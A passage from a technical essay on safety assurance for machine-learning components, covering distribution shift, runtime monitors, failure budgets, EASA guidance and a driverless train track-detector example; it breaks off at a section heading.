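*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* measures how much such disturbances affect a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The researchers trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, by a strict standard for the position of the box it draws around the runway. Strong artificial fog raised this error rate to 29.3%, and strong sensor noise to 81.6%.

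### The same detector in a foggier region

Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 0.5% of images in clear weather and on 10% in fog. Where fog makes up 2% of the images,

total error = 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.69%

The carmaker then sells the same car in a region where fog makes up 20% of the images:

total error = 0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.4%

The error is about 3.5 times as high, although the model and its error rate in each kind of weather have not changed. Fog causes 29% of the model's mistakes in the original region and 83% in the new one. If the requirement allows a total error of 1%, the detector meets it only when less than about 5.3% of the images are foggy.

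To repeat this calculation for another region, developers need the error for each condition, not just the total of 0.69%. Even those errors may be different in the new region, because its fog may be denser than the fog in the test.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

The most detailed field evidence comes from medicine. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic based the original version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

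In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on more than 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured its AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 (University of Michigan IHPI, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model raised an alert in nearly one in five stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

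Much of that gap may come from differences in how the model was evaluated, not from distribution shift. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. A model that looks good at predicting what doctors have already noticed will do worse by the researchers' criteria, even with identical patients.

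Comparisons between hospitals are better evidence of shift. The original Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with scores ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

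Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined the scores it produced in live use during 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
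|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But a score of 30 would raise an alert in Michigan but not at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. Some of this variation comes from the tuning, which gave each site a slightly different model. Wong and colleagues also point to differences between patients, as the model did better where sepsis tended to start early, often in the emergency department, and worse at specialist centres with more complex cases.

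The last row of the table concerns a patient's first hour, when the model's scores are unreliable unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. If those patients get no useful warning, the 60% caught in Michigan falls to about 42% of all cases. A hospital with a slower laboratory would do worse with the same model and the same patients. The study began as soon as each site installed the new version and was not designed to show how performance changes over the years.

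### Crashes in poor visibility

Evidence from the road is more limited. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA was investigating about 3.2 million Teslas that had used the company's "Full Self-Driving" software. The Chinese outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying the US site Electrek, reports that the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view.

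The investigation was still open and had not established fault. Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would also require knowing how far the cars drove in such conditions. Still, the cases show that a threat list for a camera-only system should include glare, fog and dust, which can affect all forward cameras at once. Tesla had removed the front radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021.

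### How runtime monitors recognise trouble

A runtime monitor checks inputs or outputs during operation and can trigger a safe response. The simplest monitors reject any output whose confidence score is too low. They need almost no extra computation, but they depend on the model giving low scores to inputs it is likely to get wrong. A classifier whose only classes are "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian" has to divide 100% among those three, and may label a horse "cyclist" with 97% confidence.

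*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) calls this approach fundamentally flawed because a model trained only to tell known classes apart has not learned to recognise an unknown one. The objection also applies to monitors that use the model's internal values. It is a strong argument against using these monitors to find unfamiliar inputs, but a weaker one against using them to find wrong answers, because a car doesn't need to reject an unfamiliar image if its detector still gives the right answer.

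Other monitors measure how far an input lies from the training data. They often use features, the values that a network calculates on its way to an answer. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the list of features for the new input, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how they vary, individually and together. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If image brightness averages 120 with a standard deviation of 20, an image with a brightness of 180 has a distance of 3. The monitor raises an alarm when d exceeds a chosen limit.

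Some checks use information from outside the model. An aircraft can compare its position with the approach path its runway detector was designed for. Software can check whether a detected pedestrian vanishes from one video frame to the next. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds a general-purpose model, trained separately from the detector, to predict when the detector has missed a person. This can help when the detector's own features look normal, but the two models may still fail on the same inputs.

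### Measured misses and false alarms

The runway study tested three monitors, alone and together. A position check rejected images taken outside the permitted approach path. An appearance check rejected images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges. A feature check rejected detections whose internal values fell outside the ranges produced by correct detections in training. All figures are percentages of the 2,212 undisturbed test images.

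| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results missed | Right results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Position check | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Appearance check | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Feature check | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught about 48% of the detector's errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images. Only the feature check clearly beat chance, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

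This comparison is a little unfair to the position check, which is meant to keep the detector within its ODD and so should reject an image from outside the approach path even if the detector happens to be right. Such a rejection still leaves the pilot without the runway detector, however. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* concludes that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

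*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports a much better result with a monitor written as a rule. The detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang tested the monitor in a driving simulator, with 100 ordinary runs and 100 with added rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

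With only 31 failures and 100 ordinary runs, the true miss rate could be as high as 21% and the false alarm rate as high as 3.6% (both at 95% confidence). More importantly, Yang and Wang defined a failure as a breach of the same rule that the monitor checks, which favours the monitor. In both misses, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The proposed remedy is a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue, but a car on the road has no independent way to tell whether an object labelled a statue is a real pedestrian.

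### Why a monitor can fail on a new kind of shift

Developers choose a monitor and set its limits using examples of problems they already know about. The runway images show that testing on those examples may reveal little about other kinds. The figures are again percentages of all images.

| Disturbance | Detector wrong | Errors missed by appearance check | Errors missed by feature check |
|---|---|---|---|
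| Mild fog | 24.2 | 15.3 | 19.2 |
| Strong fog | 29.3 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Strong noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 76.9 |

The appearance check missed no errors under defocus blur, but it missed 85% of them under frosted blur, which harms the detector about as much. One likely reason is that defocus removes edges from the image, while frosted blur leaves enough of them to pass a monitor that only measures their amount. The feature check, the best of the three on undisturbed images, missed 94% of the errors under strong noise.

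The colour of an unfamiliar feature can affect whether a monitor detects it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on models that included a skin lesion classifier. The classifier's training images contained no ink marks, and the monitor had to flag images that did. Most methods detected red ink, which resembles a lesion, more easily than black, green or purple ink, although one would expect a measure of unfamiliarity to do the opposite. Purple ink was not only harder to detect than red but also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

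To rule out a quirk of the photographs as the cause, the researchers digitally recoloured the colour charts that appear in some of the images, and again found an effect for most methods. On the real images, feature-based methods lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average when the colour differed from that of a lesion, compared with 1.5 points for confidence-based methods.

This may be because the Mahalanobis distance divides each change by the normal variation in that direction. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 in the training data and another has 1. A change of 20 in the first counts as 2, while a change of 5 in the second counts as 5. Anthony and colleagues found that changes in ink colour tended to fall along the directions that already varied most, where even a large change looks harmless. Removing those directions narrowed the gap, but finding them required coloured examples.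 Varying the colours during training gave inconsistent results.

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that a monitor's performance can vary significantly with the "unfamiliar" dataset its developers chose for tuning. It proposes tuning monitors with the training data alone, which avoids an arbitrary choice but cannot show how the monitor will respond to conditions that nobody has recorded.

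### What the system does after an alarm

An alarm protects nobody until something acts on it. Yang and Wang distinguish three responses:

- Fail-safe: the system moves to a state of minimal risk. A car stops, or a medical device halts treatment and calls a clinician.
- Fail-operational: a backup takes over, preferably a simpler one that doesn't use ML.
- Fail-degraded: the system continues with reduced performance. A car slows down, leaves more distance and asks the driver to take over.

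The right response to distribution shift depends on what the system is doing. A car can stop, but an aircraft on its final approach can't, so it needs either a backup or enough height to abandon the landing. A false alarm can also create a hazard, as when a car brakes hard on a clear motorway. In a hospital, the screen should show that no reliable score is available, because staff could mistake a blank or a low number for a sign that the patient is at low risk.

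Handing control to a person takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to take over at 100 km/h, the car travels 139 metres in that time. The warning also has to be noticeable. The NHTSA investigation covers Tesla's 2024 decision to change the warning of degraded performance from red to yellow and remove its sound.

Many monitors do not indicate the cause of an alarm. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that monitors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but that their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. A car therefore cannot use a high score alone to decide whether to clean its lens, slow down for fog or stop for a strange object. Unless a separate check can identify the cause, the car's response has to be safe in all three cases.

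### Generalisation, detection and resilience

Generalisation across the ODD means that the model performs acceptably in every condition the ODD permits, not just on average. The fog example shows how to derive an error limit for one condition. If fog can make up 20% of the images, clear weather contributes 0.4 percentage points to the total error. A total limit of 1% then leaves 0.6 points for fog, so the error rate in fog must be at most 3%. A detector with a 10% error rate in fog must therefore be improved, or the ODD must exclude fog, which helps only if the car can recognise fog.

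A monitor that detects departures from the ODD therefore needs its own limits on the share of wrong outputs it lets through and the share of right outputs it rejects. Developers should measure both shares for each kind of disturbance, and keep some kinds out of tuning so that they can be used for testing. For example, they could tune the monitor on fog and noise and then test it on frosted blur. They should also compare it with random rejection at the same rate. A monitor that judges one input at a time will miss a change in the mix of familiar inputs, so the system also needs counts over longer periods. Detecting concept drift requires records of actual outcomes.

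Resilience means that the system stays safe after its inputs depart from the training distribution, even if the model performs poorly on them. For a car, this sets a time limit. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. If a person is 40 metres ahead when glare blinds the camera, the monitor and the brakes must respond within about 1.9 seconds for the car to stop in time. Engineers can test this by adding glare, fog or a blocked lens to simulated drives and measuring how long the whole system takes to reach a safe state.

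## Turning threats into properties that can be verified

A threat list identifies what could go wrong, but an assessor accepts or rejects a product against requirements. Properties link the threats to those requirements. The table shows the properties needed to address each main threat.

| Threat | Properties it calls for |
|---|---|
| Condition missing from the specification or data | Complete specification, representative data, resilience |
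| Wrong labels | Accurate data, traceability, auditability |
| Leakage between training and test data | Traceability, auditability |
| Misleading correlations | Representative data, explainability, generalisation |
| Poisoned data or compromised components | Integrity, traceability, auditability, resilience |
| Variation between training runs | Repeatability, maintainability |
| Changed behaviour after conversion | Faithful implementation, calibration |
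| Damaged weights | Faithful implementation, resilience |
| Overreliance by operators | Calibration, resilience |
| Shared causes of failure in redundant channels | Independence, representative data |
| Adversarial inputs | Complete specification, local robustness, resilience |
| Oracle attacks | Confidentiality, local robustness |
| Distribution shift | Generalisation, detection of departures from the ODD, resilience, maintainability |

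Every threat here calls for at least two properties, and most properties counter several threats. A property may therefore still be needed after one of its threats is ruled out. For example, a carmaker that records and labels all its own images may drop poisoned data from its list of threats, but it still needs traceable data because wrong labels and leakage require the same records.

One property can also mean different things for different threats. For damaged weights, resilience means that the computer detects a flipped bit and reloads the weights, while for glare it means that the car still stops in time when its camera is blinded. Engineers learn nothing about one by testing the other, so they need a separate requirement for each pair of threat and property.

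### The parts of a verifiable requirement

Khlaaf gives an example of a testable safety requirement. An automated car is required to get into the correct lane for an approaching turn, but it could do so while forcing a motorcyclist off the road. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

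The safety requirement contains a condition, a measure and a threshold. For a learned component, it usually must also specify a level of statistical confidence and which evidence is acceptable, because developers can only estimate the component's performance from a sample.

"The pedestrian detector shall be robust to bad weather and attacks" has none of these parts except a very vague condition. No test result could show that a detector breaks it. It also combines fog, which nobody aims at the car, with sabotage, which somebody does. A usable requirement for fog might look like this:

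| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Condition | Daytime fog with visibility of 50 to 200 metres, speed up to 50 km/h, a person in the car's path |
| Measure | Share of encounters in which the detector has not reported the person by the time the car is 40 metres away |
| Threshold | At most 3% |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Evidence | 500 separate encounters on roads absent from the training data, run on the car's own computer, with at most 8 misses |

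The pass mark of 8 misses in 500 encounters follows from the 3% threshold. A detector with a true miss rate of 3% would average 15 misses in the test, and would have 8 or fewer less than 5% of the time. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% would pass about 93% of the time. One with a rate of 2% also meets the requirement but would pass only about a third of the time. A test of 99 encounters with no misses allowed would provide the same confidence, but the detector with the 1% miss rate would pass it only 37% of the time. Developers with a good model may therefore prefer the longer test.

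A miss rate is the wrong measure for sabotage, because nobody knows how often it will happen. For stickers on a speed limit sign, the requirement could be that no reading of the sign makes the car brake harder than 2 metres per second squared or exceed the limit stored in its map. Conventional software can enforce both rules, and engineers can verify that software without estimating how many people carry stickers. (The map can be out of date, which is a separate threat.)

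*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes safety requirements that include both acceptable failure rates and rules for defence in depth, such as a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Such a rule sets no percentage, and an analyst can check it by going through the possible faults one by one.

Auditability and explainability are harder to verify because they have no generally accepted measure. A requirement can instead name a task, who must be able to do it, and what counts as failure. For example, an assessor picks 20 training images. An engineer from outside the project has one day to find out, using only the records, which drive each image came from, who annotated it, and which version of the labelling instructions applied. If any record is missing, the project fails the requirement.

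### EASA's steps from performance to safety

Objective SA-01 in EASA's Concept Paper requires a safety assessment of every AI-based system, including whatever is specific to ML. The risk should be no higher than that of an equivalent traditional system. EASA offers nine steps as one possible approach. Here they are for a camera system that detects other aircraft, with invented figures:

1. Describe the inputs and outputs of the model and the conventional software around it. The model draws boxes around aircraft in single images, and a tracking program connects the boxes over time.
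2. List the ways the model can fail. It can miss an aircraft, report one that isn't there, or report the wrong position.
3. Choose performance measures and provisional thresholds. For the first failure, the measure is the share of aircraft missed per image.
4. Translate the measure into a probability of failure. If the model misses 200 aircraft in 10,000 independent test images with one aircraft each, the estimate is 2%.
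5. Estimate how much worse the model could be on unseen data, and add a margin. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be about 2.3%.
6. Recalculate the probability of failure with the margin, which gives 2.3%.
7. Work out how later processing changes that probability.
8. Find out where errors are unusually common, such as dark helicopters against dark ground, and deal with them, for instance by changing the architecture or restricting the system's use.
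9. Derive the safety requirements.

The margin in step 5 comes from a bound of the form

average error in use ≤ average error measured + ε

EASA accepts deriving ε from either the complexity of the model or its results on separate data. The first method gives margins too wide to be useful for large networks, so the example uses the second. If the margin is still too wide, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system. Step 8 matters because the bound covers only the average over all inputs. A model with an average miss rate of 2.3% could miss 1% of aircraft in a clear sky and 30% near a low sun.

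Step 7 can change the result by a factor of several hundred. Suppose the tracking program loses an aircraft only when the model misses it in three successive images. If the misses are independent, the probability for any three images is 0.023³, or about 1 in 80,000. If each miss raises the chance of missing the next image to 50%, the probability is 0.023 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1 in 170.

In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out that some errors are isolated and disappear when a single pixel changes. Others occur where training data are scarce or the task is harder, and in those regions one error makes the next more likely. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues therefore want developers to study average errors separately in different parts of the input space.

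EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in ML to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also finds only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the system's operation into evidence about the ML component. Applicants will have to justify much of steps 4 to 7 themselves.

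### A failure budget

EASA's steps start with the model's measured performance, whereas a failure budget starts with the tolerable risk and works down to the model. In aviation that risk is very low. The National Academies put the 2022 fatality risk on commercial jets at 0.11 per million flights, or about one fatal accident in 25,000 years of daily flights.

Suppose the hazard analysis for the aircraft detector allows 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. A demand is a situation in which the detector has to work, here another aircraft on a collision course. If there are 0.1 demands an hour, or one every ten hours, then

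tolerable failures per demand = 10⁻⁷ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

An independent monitor catches 99% of the model's failures and triggers a safe response each time. Only 1% of the failures remain dangerous, so the model's own failure rate p has to satisfy

0.01 × p ≤ 10⁻⁶, which gives p ≤ 10⁻⁴

The model is therefore allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. This limit depends heavily on the share of errors the monitor catches. The three runway monitors described earlier together caught about 48% of the detector's errors. If the monitor here caught the same share, the model could fail only about 1.9 times in a million demands, a limit hardly easier to meet than the one without a monitor.

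A limit of 10⁻⁴ may already be too strict for current methods. In *Perspectives on AI-ML Safety Assurance*, Ledinot, Quere and colleagues (2024) describe a reliability ceiling of roughly one error per 1,000 inferences (runs of the model). They argue that fault-tolerant design and careful development, even together, cannot compensate for this error rate. Their minimum requirement is no more than one error per 100,000 inferences, which they propose to reach by specifying and verifying whole regions of the input space instead of single points.

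Their figures are per inference, while the budget is per demand. A detector examines many images during one encounter, so it can catch in a later image what it missed in an earlier one. A model at the ceiling might therefore meet the budget, but only if its errors in successive images are largely unrelated.

### How many tests the budget requires

Suppose a model fails on each demand with probability p, and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, the team needs enough tests that a model exactly at the limit would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − C:

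(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

For small p, the team needs about 3/p tests without a failure to reach 95% confidence, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For p = 10⁻⁴, the exact number is 29,956. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 tests. The team has to choose the plan in advance, because extending a test after each failure until the result looks good makes the stated confidence false.

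The 95% means that a model whose true failure rate is at or above the limit would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. Cima and colleagues warn that people often misread it as a 95% chance that the true failure rate is below the limit. Even a model with a tenth of the limit's failure rate would pass only 74% of the time, so developers need a model that fails far less often than the requirement allows.

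Developers must also show that the monitor works. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of the model's failures, they must test it on 299 failures, and it must catch them all. If the model fails once in 10,000 demands, collecting 299 natural failures takes about 3 million demands, as many as testing the complete system directly against a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per demand. Dividing the failure budget between the model and the monitor therefore reduces testing only if developers can produce realistic failures on purpose. This is a considerable assumption, because monitors that work well on one kind of artificial disturbance can do badly on another.

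Collecting even 30,000 demands is hard. At 0.1 demands an hour, collecting them would take 300,000 hours of operation, or 34 years without a break. Thirty thousand images from a few encounters are no substitute, because errors in neighbouring images are related. Developers have to stage or simulate most of the encounters and show that these resemble real ones.

### Attackers and shifted conditions

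Khlaaf's objection that software fails systematically, not at random, applies here too, since a frozen model that misses a particular image will miss it every time. This is a good reason not to treat a model like a part that wears out, but the calculation is still meaningful because the situations the model encounters vary unpredictably. The resulting failure rate describes a particular model under particular operating conditions, and it may no longer hold if either changes.

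Suppose the model always fails to detect a certain kind of glider, which appears in one of every 100,000 demands. A test of 30,000 demands has only a 26% chance of including one. If the aircraft moves to a region where this glider appears in one of every 1,000 demands, the failure rate from these gliders alone is 10⁻³, ten times the limit, even though the original test was sound for the region it sampled.

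An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so a low failure rate on random inputs provides no protection. A requirement against attacks needs other evidence, such as a proof that covers every permitted alteration, a trial by skilled attackers with a stated amount of time and access, or a design that removes the access. None of these produces a failure rate per hour. A team could multiply its budget by a guess at the number of attackers, but the result would look more precise than it is.

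### Dividing a property between model and system

A requirement on the whole system can be met by parts other than the model. EASA separates the conditions the ML component is designed for from the wider conditions the complete system is designed for. When an input falls outside the component's conditions but inside the system's, perhaps because of a dirty lens, something else in the component or system has to take over from the model. When conditions fall outside both, the system cannot perform its function, and EASA expects monitoring, alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe.

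Cima and colleagues recommend giving the model as little to do as possible. Their network examines single images, and conventional tracking software handles everything that depends on time. Each part then has a simpler property to meet. The network must meet a miss rate per image, and engineers can verify the tracking software by established methods. A network that controlled the aircraft directly from camera images could not be divided this way.

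It is tempting to go further and let a simple, certified monitor guard a complex model that nobody has verified. Cima and colleagues give three reasons why this cannot be a general substitute for guarantees on the model:

- A simple safe response may not exist. Braking to a standstill is easy to program but can be dangerous on a motorway or a runway.
- Recognising danger may be as hard as the original task. A monitor that could reliably notice a missed aircraft would itself be a good aircraft detector.
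- Even a perfect monitor only detects failures. It does not make the model do its job, and the switch to a backup can introduce new faults.

These objections are strong for perception, because no simple check can reveal what the camera has missed. They are weaker where a simple rule limits the harm. In the speed limit example, the software can cap the braking without knowing whether the sign is genuine.

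### Criticality and the depth of evidence

The same failure can have very different consequences depending on who relies on the output. Cima and colleagues graded the severity of losing their aircraft detection function in two uses.

| Loss of detection | Advising a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Reported, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
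| Not reported, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Not reported, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The lower grades for the advisory use assume that pilots stay as alert to other traffic as they would be without the system. Overreliance threatens this assumption, so a team that uses these grades needs evidence that pilots keep watching for other traffic.

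A higher grade changes the evidence required mainly by lowering the threshold. If the tolerable rate in the failure budget fell from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ an hour, the model's limit would fall to 10⁻⁶ and the test would grow from 30,000 demands to 3 million. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% would add only about 54% more tests. For properties without a rate, deeper checking usually means more independent checking. One engineer might check the labelling records for a parking aid, while emergency braking might justify an outside team with its own sample and the power to reject the dataset.

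In September 2026, EASA called for assurance effort in proportion to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the AI. But Issue 02 initially excludes ML components that contain items at assurance levels A or B, the two highest, because experience is limited and some difficult objectives have no accepted means of compliance. It also forbids developers from lowering the assurance level of items inside the component. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as also "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" in its 2025 rule proposal.

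This caution seems justified. Testing alone would take 3 million independent demands, more than most projects can run, and proofs for large vision networks still cover only small regions around individual images.

### When properties conflict

Improving one property can worsen another. The best-documented conflict is between robustness and accuracy. Among the networks that Ladner and colleagues evaluated in 2026, those trained to withstand larger alterations classified far fewer ordinary photographs correctly. Part of this loss probably comes from making the networks easy to verify, so it may overstate the conflict between the two properties.

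Comparing the expected harm can help a team choose. Suppose one pedestrian detector misses 0.5% of people in ordinary scenes and 90% in scenes that an attacker has altered. A more robust one misses 2% and 5%. With a as the share of altered scenes, the two miss equally many people when

0.005(1 − a) + 0.9a = 0.02(1 − a) + 0.05a

This gives a ≈ 1.7%. If attackers alter less than 1.7% of scenes, the more robust detector causes more misses overall. The team could then keep the accurate detector and add protection elsewhere, such as a radar that can brake the car by itself.

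Explainability can conflict with performance. An engineer can follow every step a decision tree takes to reach its answer, which makes it far easier to explain than a neural network. But Delseny and colleagues list neural networks as the effective choice for inputs with very many values, such as images, and note that easily interpreted linear models perform poorly on complex problems. A tree may do well enough for a hospital risk score with ten inputs, but requiring one for a pedestrian detector would probably lead to deaths.

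Other conflicts arise from how a team uses the system:

- A stricter monitor lets fewer wrong outputs through but rejects more right ones, which makes the function less available.
- Frequent retraining keeps a model up to date, but each new version needs its own evidence.
- Detailed records help an auditor, and would also help an attacker who stole them.

Writing requirements separately can hide such conflicts until late in a project, when no model meets them all. Setting the thresholds together on one early model shows much sooner which are incompatible.

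### Process-based and property-based certification

Delseny and colleagues distinguish two ways for an authority to decide that a product is acceptable. In process-based certification, developers follow a prescribed process, and completing it provides the assurance. Most current standards work this way. In property-based certification, developers show that the product has a prescribed set of properties, and can choose how to achieve them.

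The US Federal Aviation Administration began work on a property-based approach in 2016. By 2019 it had reduced the set to three "Overarching Properties":

- Intent: the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- Correctness: the implementation performs those functions under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

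Delseny and colleagues point out that the three properties are too abstract to apply directly. Innocuity is particularly hard to apply to a neural network. In a conventional program, an engineer can find unused code and remove it. A backdoor in a neural network is also behaviour that nobody requires, but it is spread over the same weights the network uses for its intended task, such as recognising pedestrians.

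EASA tried starting from existing software and hardware standards instead, using an "abstraction layer" to extract the properties behind them. This approach draws on decades of experience, but those standards were not written for learned components.

The main objection to property-based certification is that someone must prove the chosen properties cover everything certification is meant to ensure. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues saw no consensus on an acceptable set, and later lists still differ. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a European list for military systems, groups its properties under systems engineering, security and safety. The security group includes confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality is not among the eight DEEL properties, so a product could satisfy all eight and still let an attacker copy the model from its answers.

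Process-based certification has a similar gap. It assumes that disciplined developers leave few dangerous mistakes. Long experience supports this assumption for conventional software, but not yet for ML. ISO/PAS 8800 states, in a passage quoted by Critical Systems Labs, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

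The two approaches can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Prescribing a process can catch careless labelling before it causes measurable harm, and requiring a property can reveal a poor model even when everyone followed the process. A list of threats also helps to test the set of properties. If no property addresses a listed threat, such as an oracle attack, the set has a gap. This check cannot prove that the set is complete, because it misses gaps related to unlisted threats.

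## Worked example of a track detector for a driverless train

Driverless metros have run for more than ten years, but only on closed lines. On a regional line, the driver has to spot people and fallen trees on the track. From 2022 to 2025, the German research project safe.trAIn studied how to show that a system with ML components could safely take over this task. Schnitzer uses one of those components, the track detector, to show how to turn a list of concerns into checkable requirements.

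### The detector and the safety target

The track detector receives a camera image and marks each pixel with 1 if it shows the track and 0 if it doesn't. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) describes the rest of the system, which includes other detectors that look for people and large objects, some of them without AI, as well as laser scanners, satellite positioning and a digital map. If the track detector's mask leaves out a stretch of track, the system may classify a person standing there as not in the train's way.

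The safety target applies to the whole obstacle detection function. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, report that the project's safety experts derived it from event trees, and that it corresponds to safety integrity level 2:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall = missed obstacles / all obstacles ≤ 1%

They chose a rate per demand because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year.

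Schnitzer measures the track detector's performance by intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels marked as track in both the mask and the correct label, divided by the number marked as track in at least one of them. If the track covers 10,000 pixels, and the mask includes 9,000 of them plus 500 that aren't track, the IoU is 9,000 / 10,500, or 0.86.

IoU barely penalises a detector for missing distant track, because that track takes up very few pixels. Schnitzer does not discuss this weakness. On straight, level track, the share of track pixels beyond a distance d is (d₀/d)², where d₀ is the distance to the nearest visible point. If d₀ is 10 metres, an otherwise perfect mask that misses all track beyond 100 metres still has an IoU of 0.99. But a train at 100 km/h that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared takes about 550 metres to stop, so the requirements need separate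 scores for near and distant track.

### The four steps

Schnitzer calls the method the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. It has four steps:

1. Select the concerns that apply. A team of safety, AI and railway experts strikes entries from a published catalogue and adds what is missing.
2. Break each concern into goals specific to the system. "Lack of robustness" is too broad to measure, but developers can measure how well the detector copes with droplets on the lens.
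3. Write at least one verifiable requirement for each goal.
4. Apply measurements and remedies at the right stage of the life cycle, and repeat until the detector meets every requirement.

Some requirements need no measurement. To guard against poor design choices, for example, Schnitzer suggests that at least n independent experts approve the written reasons for each choice, with n depending on the criticality of the application. The team keeps a table with a row for each combination of concern, life-cycle stage, requirement, measure and component. An engineer responsible for data collection can then filter the table to show only the rows relevant to that work.

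Schnitzer applies the method to three concerns considered especially critical for the train.

| Concern | Goal | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Label errors | The labelling process ensures accuracy | Labelling follows quality guidelines, and annotators pass a test on them |
| Label errors | Developers know how accurate the labels are and how errors affect the model | People review more than x% of labels, and degraded labels lower the model's score by at most ε |
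| Label errors | Software finds wrong labels | Developers correct or remove every image whose label scores below v |
| Synthetic data | Performance is similar on real and synthetic images | The scores differ by at most ε |
| Synthetic data | The model processes both kinds similarly | Its internal values differ by at most ε |
| Robustness | Adversarial attacks are not relevant | Experts approve a written argument |
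| Robustness | The detector copes with the conditions in the ODD | It scores at least v under each condition |
| Robustness | No unknown weaknesses remain | It scores at least v on images made to reveal them |

### Requirements for the labels

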